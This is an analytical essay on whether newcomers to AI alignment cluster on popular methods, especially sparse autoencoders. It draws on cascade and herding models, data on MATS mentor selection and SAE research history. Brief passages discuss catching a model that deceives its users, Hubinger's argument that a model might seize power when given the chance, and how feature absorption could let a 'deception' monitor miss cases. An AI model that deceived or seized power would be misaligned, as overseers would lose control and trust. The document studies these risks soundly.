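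Nanda limits the training argument to an early and fairly short period. His 2025 guide recommends at most a month of full-time study, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. He says beginners should start worrying about fads only after that. His main example of a recent fad is incremental work on SAEs, including some of his own papers. On this timetable, beginners can ignore a method's popularity for about two months. That period includes Ana's hackathon and most end-of-course projects, but not a 12-week fellowship in which she is supposed to write a paper.

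The argument fails if the first project decides what Ana does for the next five years. A reader of Nanda's guide had this worry and asked how long to spend comparing research agendas before committing to one. Nanda suggested learning some basics and trying a small project, perhaps over a weekend. He thought this would teach people more about whether the work suited them than a lot of reading would, but conceded that it helped less in working out which research matters most.

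Each step Ana takes with SAEs makes the next more likely, though none commits her to them. Her hackathon project counts as direct experience when she applies to an interpretability stream. She spends 12 weeks there and then, like about three-quarters of MATS fellows, continues for another 6 to 12 months. By the end she may have spent 15 months on one method. Nanda calls papers the best credential for a job, and all of hers are about SAEs.

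By a rough calculation, even a small effect of this kind could outweigh the time saved. In the comparison above, starting with the SAE project saves Ana 108 hours. Suppose that work on the popular method turns out to be worth a quarter less than work on the best alternative. Staying with it for five years, or about 9,000 hours of work, would then lose her the equivalent of 2,250 hours. The time saved would be worth it only if starting on the popular method raised her chance of staying there by less than about five percentage points (108 / 2,250). The one-quarter figure is invented, and if the popular method is actually the better one, she loses nothing by staying with it.

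## The case that newcomers are herding

Critics of the clustering make several complaints that are easy to confuse but don't depend on one another. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks newcomers drift towards easy problems. Segerie thought too many of them had chosen interpretability, whatever their reasons. Others suspect that newcomers copy one another. Only copying is herding in the strict sense, which means choosing something because others chose it rather than on one's own evidence.

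### Drifting towards easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compared the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He assumed that most alignment researchers were doing something similar and tried to explain why.

Most of his explanation is about who stays in the field. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which two models argue and a judge decides between them. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep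 paying him. It is easy to see that Bob has results but hard to measure whether they make humanity safer.

Newcomers can cluster on the same methods without copying each other. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between an easy problem and a hard one. Within a few months, 80 per cent of those on the easy problem have a result, but only 10 per cent of those on the hard one do. If only people with results continue, 40 remain on the easy problem and 5 on the hard one, so the easy problem's share rises from 50 to 89 per cent. This would happen even if the hard problem were ten times as important. As Wentworth acknowledged, it would also happen if the easy problem were the right one to work on. Selection could therefore explain the clustering without showing that it is a mistake.

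However, this kind of selection takes months, and newcomers cluster sooner than that. At ARENA in June 2023, almost everyone had chosen interpretability by the end of a short course, before there was much time for funders to turn people down or for people to get discouraged and leave. Earlier rounds of selection may still have influenced what the course taught.

Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. Carol, another invented newcomer, is working on Alice's problem when she notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would notice a problem, so researchers couldn't fix it by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether a solution could avoid relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to something easier. She may later justify this by saying that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AIs will solve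 the hard part. Most often, Wentworth thought, she just doesn't ask whether her work helps with superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful.

This part is difficult to test. Wentworth wrote that people who flinch from a hard problem will always find some rationalisation, so nothing Carol says in her defence could count as evidence against him. But a beginner who spends two months on a simplified problem, as Nanda advises, would give much the same reasons as Carol and might be right.

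Wentworth blamed recruitment through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. He thought these clubs mostly attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, while progress on the core problems took roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. Ana, a physicist, is close to the recruit he wants, yet an SAE project would still help her at the hackathon, in her application and in her choice of stream. Better training would help her escape that pressure only if it let her make visible progress on a hard problem fairly quickly. Wentworth thinks physicists often can, but his main example is the crowd at a theory conference, and people at such conferences have usually already found something to work on.

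Biology offers firmer evidence of streetlight effects. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that a few physical, chemical and biological properties of a human gene, together with what was known about related genes in laboratory organisms, accurately predicted how many papers scientists had published on it. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) found that diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. In a laboratory experiment from the same paper, revealing the value of an attractive project also led to fewer breakthroughs, because more participants relied on other people's exploration instead of producing new data.

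An early success with SAEs could have had the same effect if it was good enough to keep people from looking elsewhere. But the comparison is loose, because biologists can usually recognise a breakthrough afterwards, whereas alignment researchers still disagree about which problems matter. People can also make hard problems easier to work on. In an online argument over the same complaint, one participant pointed out that no topic is under a streetlight until someone builds one. Bloom and others made SAEs easier to study by releasing trained ones, but nobody has yet done the same for Ana's delegation project.

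### Whether interpretability deserved so many people

Segerie's complaint was about the value of the work. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he disagreed with most of the 20 reasons Nanda had listed for thinking that interpretability could make AI safer. He saw one of those reasons, the hope of catching a model that deceives its users, as the main motive for the research.

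One version of this hope is to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. An SAE's dictionary is an attempt at such a list. Segerie thought the plan would fail because a single feature is rarely dangerous by itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation may be built from harmless pieces, such as the date, its location and what its users need, and removing them would make the model less useful.

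There may also be no deceptive plan to find. Segerie quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argued that a model with no chance to seize power may never have thought about it, but might still do so if a chance came. Segerie expected that anyone who did discover a deceptive model would probably do so through ordinary prompting.

He still thought interpretability was an excellent way to attract technical people, and called it a "honeypot" for junior researchers, but he thought most of them would then do better to work on something else. His suggestions included benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and technical work to support regulation. He also worried that applicants rejected from the popular MATS streams were losing motivation. He said he had erred towards claims that were too strong.

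The commenter who agreed with Segerie about junior researchers objected to the rest of his approach, arguing that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by listing its practical uses and that a young science should look for deep puzzles that give quick feedback. Someone can value interpretability highly and still think too many newcomers chose it, because even the best area in the field can benefit less from one more person than a neglected area would.

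A simple model shows how good interpretability would have to be to justify a given share. Suppose there are five areas and that each produces value in proportion to the square root of the number of people in it, so that quadrupling the people doubles the value. Interpretability is *a* times as valuable as each of the other four when staffing is equal. The total is highest when one more person would add the same amount in every area, which happens when interpretability's share is

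a² / (a² + 4).

If interpretability is twice as valuable as each alternative, it should have half of the people (4 / 8). That is close to its share of the MATS talks in winter 2023–24, which was 52 per cent. To justify the 14 out of 16 at ARENA, it would have to be more than five times as valuable. The square root is an assumption, and training projects don't have to match the ideal mix for the field. Still, the example shows why "interpretability is the best area" does not fully answer Segerie.

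Overweighting doesn't imply copying, though. Segerie recalled that he looked for a way to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, and took up interpretability "without asking too many questions". That is closer to Wentworth's streetlight effect than to imitation. A comment under an article in Transformer, an AI newsletter, gives a similar impression. Its writer, who runs an AI safety programme, remembered supporting a surge of interpretability teams at AI Safety Camp in 2021 because the research seemed cool. The writer thought it had "nerdsniped many", meaning that the puzzles absorbed people who might have done something more useful.

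### How sensible people can copy a mistake

Newcomers who don't know which method is best may treat popularity as evidence. This is often reasonable. If 20 people have chosen SAEs, Ana might assume they know something she doesn't. But most of the 20 may have reasoned the same way.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how badly herding can turn out. In an information cascade, each person sensibly ignores their own evidence and copies those before them. For example, suppose people choose one after another between two methods, A and B, and A is better. Each person has a private hint that is right 60 per cent of the time. They can see earlier choices but not the hints behind them, and they flip a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

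The first person follows their hint. The second can work out what that hint was. If their own hint agrees with it, they make the same choice, and if not, they flip a coin. After two choices there are three possibilities:

| First two choices | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Both B | 0.4 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.28 |
| One of each | ½ × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |

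Suppose Ana is third, both of the others chose B, and her hint favours A. She compares the two cases. If B is better, the chance that both others choose B is 0.48 and the chance that her hint favours A is 0.4, which multiply to 0.192. If A is better, those chances are 0.28 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.168. The probability that B is better is therefore 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.168), or 53 per cent, so Ana chooses B even though her hint was right.

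Her choice tells the fourth person nothing, because she would have chosen B whatever her hint. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as Ana, and so is the four-hundredth. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third person starts afresh. Sooner or later two people in such a pair agree, and the chance that they agree on the worse method is

0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28) = 0.368, or about 37 per cent.

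One person following a hint alone would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, and the cascade is wrong 37 per cent of the time however many people join, so the group gains very little from its size. If people chose independently and then took a majority vote, the majority would be wrong only about 13 per cent of the time with 31 people and about 2 per cent with 101.

A cascade is also easy to break. Everyone in it knows it may rest on two early choices, so a small amount of public evidence can lead people to rely on their own hints again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for 1,000 people whose hints were right 75 per cent of the time. With no public evidence, the group settled on the better option 81 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent with an average of one public hint, no more accurate than a private one, and to 98 per cent with an average of ten.

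In the laboratory, people copy less than this theory implies. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* combined 13 experiments based on the cascade model, covering 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people. When participants would have done best to ignore their own hint and follow others, they earned on average only 53 per cent of what they could have. The average participant gave up their own hint only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, according to a passage from his research quoted in the blog post *The Wisdom Of Others*.

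Ana's odds in the example were only 1.14 to 1 (0.192 / 0.168), so the average participant in her place would have followed their own hint. This stubbornness helps the group. If everyone follows their own hint until the odds against it pass 2 to 1, and knows that the others do too, a cascade starts only when one method leads by three choices. The chance of settling on the worse method then falls to 1 / (1 + 1.5³), or about 23 per cent. Newcomers to alignment may be less stubborn, because they have little idea how far to trust their own judgment, whereas participants in such experiments usually know how reliable their hints are.

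### Failing alone and failing in company

Newcomers might also copy others to protect their reputations, even when they believe another method is better. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about how employers see them can rationally ignore what they know and imitate other managers, although investors would be better off if they didn't. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding* (2011), sum up the motive as "share the blame". The argument depends on able people seeing parts of the same truth, so that they tend to be right or wrong together.

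Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between two methods, only one of which will work. An employer thinks each of them is as likely to be able as not. Able people all read the evidence in the same way and choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else chooses at random. Once the results are in, the employer revises the chance that Ana is able:

| | Ana chose the same method as Ben | Ana chose differently |
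|---|---|---|
| Ana's project succeeds | 65% | 53% |
| Ana's project fails | 46% | 13% |

Two able people would have agreed, so if Ana and Ben disagree, at least one of them isn't able. If Ana alone fails, the employer will mostly doubt her. If both fail, the employer can blame evidence that would have misled anyone. Even when Ana succeeds, she looks better if Ben made the same choice. So if she knows what Ben chose, copying him is safer for her reputation, whatever she thinks of the method.

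A researcher with a long record has much less to lose from failing alone. If the employer had started out 99 per cent sure that Ana was able, such a failure would have lowered this only to 94 per cent. When a newcomer has no publications, one project may be most of the evidence an employer has.

In a published comment on the model, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that reputational herding usually arises even when people's evidence is independent, so able people needn't make the same mistakes for it to occur. Someone who wants to look right will choose the option most likely to succeed, and an earlier person's choice is evidence of which one that is. In this version, people copy because it makes them less likely to fail, even though failing in company is no less embarrassing than failing alone.

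The best evidence that this pressure is stronger for beginners comes from finance. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after controlling for accuracy, over forecasts that departed from the consensus.

Analysts make frequent forecasts that anyone can check against the company's results. A 12-week alignment project is much harder to judge, and careful work on an unusual question may impress a mentor even if it fails. But if employers can't easily judge the research, they may rely more on whether they recognise the method. The funders MATS interviewed preferred existing directions to speculative ones. That gives newcomers some reason to avoid speculative work, but it doesn't show that anyone chose SAEs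 for that reason.

### Herding or agreement

Newcomers have more information than the people in the cascade model. They can read papers and criticisms, test a method over a weekend, and ask why someone chose it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of research on learning from others and concludes that it can pool information efficiently or stop people learning altogether. Seeing other people's reasons as well as their choices should help newcomers avoid the second outcome. If Ana reads that an SAE feature performed worse than a linear probe, she has public evidence that can break a cascade.

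Another difference is that people in the 1992 model choose one after another, while applicants in the same round rank streams at about the same time, usually without seeing one another's rankings. Most copying would therefore have to be from earlier cohorts or from mentors. Mentors have better information, but this doesn't always prevent a cascade. In the model, a better-informed person who chooses late can break a cascade, but if that person chooses first, everyone else follows. Mentors usually choose first, because they write the project lists. Newcomers who follow them may well do better than they would alone, but the cohort's choice is then only as good as the mentors' judgment.

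Newcomers can also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. If 31 of them read the same convincing demonstration and each decides to work on the method, none of them is herding, but they may all be wrong. If such a demonstration points to the better method 60 per cent of the time, the whole group is wrong 40 per cent of the time, slightly more often than in the cascade. So even if newcomers weren't copying each other, their choice might not be well founded.

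Practical benefits can produce the same pattern. A popular method has better tools and more people who can help, so Ana may do better by joining the crowd even if its members chose at random. Conformity should then get stronger as the crowd grows, whereas a cascade stays fragile however many people join it. If many newcomers chose other methods after one modest negative result, while the tools and mentors stayed the same, that would suggest a cascade. A slow decline in the method's popularity after strong negative results would fit shared evidence or practical benefits better.

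The clearest evidence would come from asking newcomers which methods they prefer before they see what others have chosen. A programme could describe several methods to applicants and the evidence for each, without saying how popular they are, and ask for a private ranking with reasons. If the rankings already agreed, later clustering would look like independent agreement. In the cascade example, about 40 per cent of private hints point to the worse method, yet almost everyone ends up on the same one. If applicants' private rankings varied in a similar way but their final choices converged, that would suggest herding, unless a shortage of places or a mentor's decision explained it.

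The programme could then show a random half of the applicants how many people had previously chosen each method, and let everyone revise their rankings. If only the applicants who saw the numbers moved the popular method up their rankings, its popularity must have influenced them. They might still have done so because they wanted colleagues who could help with their code, so the programme would need to promise everyone the same tools and support, whichever method they chose.

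## The case for correcting the mix through mentor selection

A programme could also change the projects it offers newcomers without trying to change their motives. On this view, the popular method may be the right choice for each newcomer, even though too many of them end up using it.

Suppose 60 newcomers can choose between two methods. Method A has a 40 per cent chance of proving useful, method B has a 30 per cent chance, and the outcomes are independent. If everyone chooses A, the chance that at least one of them has worked on something useful is 40 per cent. If half of them move to B, that chance rises to 58 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). But each person who moves lowers their own chance from 40 to 30 per cent, so nobody has a personal reason to move.

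Whether the cohort should split depends on how much each extra person adds. On average, 24 people work on a useful method if everyone chooses A, and 21 if they split. If each extra person on a useful method adds the same amount, the whole cohort should stay on A. If the first 30 people on a method do most of what can be done with it, the cohort should split.

### A portfolio of research bets

MATS is the main programme to have acted on this reasoning. It aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that might help even if some of them fail. In choosing mentors for winter 2023–24, its executives mainly asked:

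- How much would more work on this agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
- What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
- Could the agenda open up a new paradigm, if the field turns out to need one?
- How much experience does the person have of research and mentoring?
- What would they do without support from MATS?
- How would supporting them affect the ideas and talent in the wider field?

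MATS couldn't select mentors just by scoring each candidate separately and taking the highest scorers, because a mentor's value depends on which other mentors MATS has already chosen.

MATS also worried that it might steer the field by accident. It had about 60 scholars and estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. Suppose 100 of those 500 worked on interpretability, and MATS then ran six cohorts of 60 with 44 per cent of scholars in that area, the same share as in winter 2023–24. If all the scholars stayed in the field and in their areas, interpretability's share of the field would rise from 20 to 30 per cent.

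Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that a programme's early choice of research directions has "massive founder effects". He had picked the second cohort's mentors himself, mostly people whose writing had influenced him or who were around the office where he spent his time. As the programme grew, this began to seem like an arbitrary way to shape the field.

People disagreed about what a good portfolio would contain. After the summer 2023 programme, a reader objected that too many of the projects were on evaluations and mechanistic interpretability. The reader suspected MATS of focusing too much on projects with clear feedback and easily recognised results, at the expense of speculative and neglected work.

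MATS replied that the mix reflected the programme's purpose. It mainly supported "prosaic" alignment, work on AI systems built much like today's, and thought that projects that frequently "touch reality" often had the highest expected value. It also backed speculative work as a hedge and for what it might uncover, citing that summer's projects on agent foundations and cooperative AI. When someone else asked what the shares should have been, the critic guessed half as much or less.

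MATS also had little room to choose a different mix that summer. It turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor, so the mix depended almost entirely on who volunteered.

### The decision to cut interpretability

Half a year later, MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability had grown too large and planned to reduce its share when it next chose mentors and gave them places. It wanted more work on evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check). It also planned to support more governance mentors and set up an advisory board of senior researchers to help with selection.

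The plan for summer 2024 was more modest than this list suggests. Interpretability would fall from 44 to 35 per cent of scholar research, oversight and control would rise from 17 to 27 per cent, and evaluations would fall from 18 to 17 per cent. Everything else, including governance and agent foundations, would stay at 21 per cent. The effective number of areas would rise from 3.3–3.9 to 3.7–4.5, but almost all of the change was from one kind of hands-on technical work to another. The plan did little to add the speculative research that the critic of 2023 had wanted.

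Governance was hard for MATS to expand because few people in that area wanted to mentor there. MATS approached seven potential governance mentors for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It then contacted 25 for the next rounds and heard from seven more. A commenter who worked in AI policy thought MATS was treating its scholars' interests as fixed when they depended on whom it selected. The commenter pointed to ERA, another fellowship, which planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance or technical governance. MATS thought programmes like ERA were already using much of the available talent. If so, MATS could have expanded its governance work only by competing with them for mentors.

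### From advisers to projects

By winter 2024–25, MATS had far more mentors to choose from. It received 87 mentor applications requesting a total of 223 scholars, and had about 80 places. MATS has some say at every stage of its selection process, which it called a "chain of trust". It chooses advisers, who choose mentors, who choose scholars, who often choose their own projects.

MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30, and got the 12 who were available. Six of them worked on some form of interpretability and one on agent foundations, though most worked in several fields. The advisers mainly rated applicants in areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted everyone with an average rating of 7 or more. It then picked some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset any biases among the advisers.

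| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency (agent foundations, cooperative AI and similar) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

Interpretability had 28 per cent of the applicants but only 18 per cent of the accepted mentors. Its share then rose to 23 per cent of scholars, because its mentors received more places each. The allocation of places therefore undid about half of the reduction from mentor selection. There can be good reasons to give an experienced mentor four scholars and a new mentor only one, but doing so favours established areas, which tend to have more experienced mentors.

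Mentors then choose among the people who apply to their streams. For most of its history, according to an unsigned MATS analysis, MATS let each stream review its own applicants, so it could change the mix mainly by choosing mentors and setting the number of places. If MATS offers fewer interpretability streams, Ana will probably be less likely to get in, and someone with different skills will be more likely to. She won't be moved to a governance stream instead. The correction therefore changes who enters the field through MATS at least as much as what any one person works on.

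Scholars choose their projects last, usually with their mentor, and might adopt the mentor's views. In a reply to critics, MATS wrote that it told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor thinks without assuming the mentor is right. A month into the in-person phase, scholars had to submit a plan explaining how their project would help, and several had switched mentors when their interests changed.

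That may improve individual projects, but it doesn't stop a whole track from settling on one tool. MATS had planned less interpretability for the summer 2024 cohort, but that was also the cohort in which most of the listed interpretability papers involved SAEs. Advisers could watch for this, because applications describe the projects a mentor might supervise. But advisers judge mentors months before the projects begin, and seven mentors with different plans may all have moved to the same method by then.

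### Advisers, weaker mentors and funders

The advisers may share the preference for popular methods that they are supposed to correct. After a commenter complained that totals by field gave outsiders little to check, MATS named ten of the twelve advisers. They included Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Ethan Perez, all of whom had also been MATS mentors. MATS ignored advisers' ratings of themselves, but an adviser could still favour other people's work on the same method.

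In the winter figures, half the advisers worked on interpretability, yet interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate, which doesn't suggest simple favouritism. The advisers may have been strict about work they knew well, or MATS may have passed over many interpretability applicants in the middle band. We can't tell which from the published totals.

A single cut-off is also a problem if a 7 means different things in different fields. Suppose advisers on agent foundations give a point less than advisers on evaluations for work of equal quality. A mentor who would score 7.5 in evaluations would then score 6.5 in agent foundations and have to rely on MATS's wish for variety to be selected. MATS tried to allow for this by paying special attention to specialists' ratings in some neglected areas. It also added five advisers for summer 2025, at least two of whom, Jesse Clifton and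 Caspar Oesterheld, had worked on cooperation between AI systems. Adding advisers helps less if they have all formed their views from the same few papers, because averaging their scores won't remove a shared mistake.

Choosing for variety could also leave some newcomers with weaker mentors. MATS limits this risk with its rule of thumb of not rejecting any mentor rated 7 or above to make room for a neglected area. At worst, a mentor rated 5 replaces one rated just under 7. That is still a real loss for a fellow who has only 12 weeks and needs a mentor who can spot a failing project.

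A program can add variety with less loss of mentor quality when it has more good mentors to choose from. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in summer 2026. MATS accepted roughly the top 10 per cent and rejected the bottom 40 per cent. About half of the accepted mentors came from the group in between, where MATS considered past ratings and merit and favoured agendas it thought deserved a boost. Kidd imagined a portfolio with perhaps 20 different "moonshot bets", each small but together making up a large part of the portfolio.

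Some of the work that MATS turns away will continue elsewhere. Kidd estimated that at least 100 rejected mentors were good enough to take part, and for the last two or three years he has passed the names of such mentors on to other programmes. If many of them work on interpretability, cutting interpretability at MATS may change the field's mix less than it changes MATS's.

Funders also limit the choice of mentors. MATS acknowledged in 2023 that its portfolio partly depended on funders' preferences, and said it wanted a wider range of funders so that it could support more speculative research. Kidd told Haimes that he had tried to work out how Open Philanthropy, a major funder now called Coefficient Giving, made its decisions. He then built the selection committee from the kinds of experts it consulted or would consult.

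Haimes saw this as a warning sign. Kidd denied that MATS chose mentors to please its funder, and said it hadn't consulted Coefficient Giving on these decisions for at least two and a half years. He thought some other funders had been more selective about the research they wanted MATS to support. But a funder can have influence without giving instructions. If MATS and Coefficient Giving rely on similar experts, they will tend to overlook the same areas, and a mentor rejected by one will have trouble getting support from the other.

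### Programmes that start from project proposals

AI Safety Camp and SPAR choose proposals for particular projects, and the project leads can be much less senior than a typical MATS mentor.

| | MATS | AI Safety Camp | SPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the topic | Mentor, often with the fellow | Project lead | Mentor |
| What the organisers judge | The mentor, with advice from experts | The proposal, after helping to improve it | The proposal and the mentor's experience |
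| Who picks the newcomers | Mentor, with matching by both sides' rankings | Project lead | Mentor |
| Usual minimum experience for leading research | No fixed level; depends on advisers' ratings | One year of a PhD, a research programme or similar | Similar to a late PhD student or a MATS scholar |

AI Safety Camp had a broader mix than MATS in early 2024, when the two programmes overlapped. *AISC 2024* (Pochinkov, 2023) summarised 29 proposed projects. Six (21 per cent) came under mechanistic interpretability, four were on agent foundations, and four aimed to restrict AI development by means such as copyright law or messages to Congress. The categories are loose, since a project on small models that write children's stories came under evaluations but was also meant to advance mechanistic interpretability. Counting it as interpretability would raise the share to 24 per cent, still well below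 the 37 per cent of talks at MATS.

This variety comes partly from the open call and partly from the organisers' strong views. In its call for 2026 projects, AI Safety Camp welcomed attempts to stop or pause AI development, which few research fellowships would support. Each applicant works on the proposal with the organiser whose ideas are closest to their own, so the organisers can influence a project before they decide whether to accept it.

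The camp's breadth comes with less experienced leaders. Its organisers said they looked for thoughtful people who might become well-known researchers, to avoid competing with other programmes for scarce mentors. A critic checked the papers listed in the camp's fundraising appeal and found only two from 2022 or later, neither at a top conference. The organisers replied that they didn't aim for prestigious publications and that the camp was for people still on the edge of the field.

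In early 2024, AI Safety Camp had 130 participants working on 26 projects, but it warned that a lack of funding might make the round its last. Donors had offered $7,000 through one website, which the camp would lose unless it raised another $21,000. The camp survived and reached its eleventh round in 2026. Funders could just as easily have doubted the camp's quality as disliked unusual projects, so the shortage is weak evidence that they punish variety.

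SPAR accepts a wide range of proposals, provided they suit a three-month project and include a clear account of how they would reduce risk. SPAR says it kept the same admission bar for mentors as it grew. Its organisers can still influence the mix, and in autumn 2025 SPAR reported that the share of projects on AI policy had risen substantially, to more than 30 of the 80-odd on offer.

One of SPAR's rules for mentors could spread a popular method from one programme to another. Senior researchers can propose any project within SPAR's focus areas, but SPAR asks junior graduate students and MATS scholars to stay close to their existing research. The rule protects newcomers from mentors who don't know the subject. But it also means that a MATS scholar who spends 15 months on sparse autoencoders and then becomes a SPAR mentor will probably offer newcomers a project on sparse autoencoders.

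## What the crowd on sparse autoencoders produced

Passing a popular method from one cohort to the next does little harm if each extra person still adds something. Supporters and critics of the clustering have their first real disagreement over whether each extra person does. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test case because many newcomers worked on them at once and other researchers have since checked the method closely.

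### What one more person adds

Suppose a method's total yield grows as log(1 + n), where n is the number of people working on it. One more person then adds

log(n + 2) − log(n + 1).

If Ana joins a method that already has 40 people, her work is worth log(42/41), or 0.024. On an equally promising method with 4 people, it would be worth log(6/5), or 0.182. So she should join the crowded method only if she thinks it is nearly eight times as promising.

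Under the logarithm, the first person adds the most. That is doubtful for a method that depends on shared tools, because someone working alone has to write the code, train the SAEs and find their own mistakes. A better formula for such a method might be n² / (n² + 400), which rises slowly at first, reaches half its maximum at 20 people and then levels off. The table shows what each person adds under the two formulas, compared with the fifth person to join.

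| Person joining | Yield grows as log(1 + n) | Yield grows as n² / (n² + 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| 5th | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 41st | 0.13 | 0.38 |

If the second formula is right, the tenth person adds more than the fifth, and the 41st still adds over a third as much. Both curves eventually flatten, so the two sides mostly disagree about how soon that happens. Between a fifth and a third of the summer 2024 MATS cohort (18 to 30 people) worked on SAEs, as did other fellowships and company teams. That crowd was much too large by the first curve, but by the second it was just past its most productive size, or well past it if the other teams count. The 400 is invented, though, so judging whether the crowd was too large also requires looking at what people made.

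### Building the method

Newcomers were involved from the start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small models, the larger with 410 million parameters. To test whether the features made sense, they had GPT-4 describe each feature from texts that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used that description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. They scored each feature by how closely the predictions matched its actual activity.

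In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than random directions or directions from older statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The SAEs also lost information. When the team replaced one layer's activity in the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

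Each SAE took less than an hour to train on a single chip, so a newcomer could do this kind of research. But the paper wasn't mainly the work of newcomers. MATS lists only one of the five authors, Cunningham, as a fellow, and the work built on an earlier report by another, Lee Sharkey.

The method would have been developed without the newcomers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight SAE designs in order of publication. The first is Anthropic's, from 4 October 2023, less than three weeks after Cunningham's paper. Anthropic must have been well into its own work when Cunningham's paper appeared, so the newcomers' main contribution was probably code that anyone could run on public models.

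Three of the other seven designs came from fellows in the summer 2024 MATS cohort. One, BatchTopK, modifies a design that allows a fixed number of active features for each word. It fixes only the average over a batch of text, so a difficult word can have more features and an easy one fewer. Barez and colleagues treat BatchTopK as one of four main alternatives to the classic SAE.

Another fellow in the same cohort proposed a very similar design called Mutual Choice, in which words also share a common budget of features. MATS counts 48 citations for the BatchTopK paper and 7 for the Mutual Choice paper, so the second project probably added little to the first.

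Duplication was a smaller problem than the choice of what to improve. Designers spent a year mostly trying to get better reconstructions from the same number of active features. They succeeded, but when Kantamneni and colleagues used all eight designs to classify text, the newer ones did only slightly better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The effort spent on tools is easier to justify. According to MATS, a scholar from summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, a group that builds interpretability tools. Joseph Bloom, the former MATS fellow who worked on SAELens and Neuronpedia, also joined Decode. Researchers who later exposed faults in SAEs used both tools. This supports the idea that a method needs a minimum number of people working on it, although only a handful built these tools.

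### A fault in the features

An SAE feature can look reliable and still miss cases for no obvious reason. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced many of these misses to the way SAEs learn. Its four joint first authors did the work at LASR Labs.

Chanin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on spelling because the right answers are known. In one trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to detect words that start with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" activated instead, and it also carried the information that the word starts with S. They call this "feature absorption".

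This happens because training penalises total feature strength. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the model's activity for the word "short" contains one unit of each. An SAE can rebuild this activity perfectly with two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also do so with one merged feature that points halfway between them and has strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the "starts with S" feature stays off.

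Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four invented features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They then tested hundreds of real SAEs, including many from Google's Gemma Scope release and some they had trained on two other models. All of them showed absorption, and none of the Gemma Scope SAEs identified first letters as well as a linear probe. Larger and sparser dictionaries tended to be worse.

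Nobody knows how often absorption affects the concepts that matter for safety. But if a "deception" feature failed in the same way, someone monitoring it could miss the cases that a more specific feature covers. The measured rates were probably too low, because the team counted a case only when the main feature was completely off and one other feature clearly took over.

This work was new, though Anthropic researchers had already noticed in July 2024 that features missed more cases than expected. Chanin and colleagues gave an explanation, a proof for the toy case and a way to measure the problem. They published within about two months of Gemma Scope's release. Barez and colleagues now list absorption among the usual tests of an SAE.

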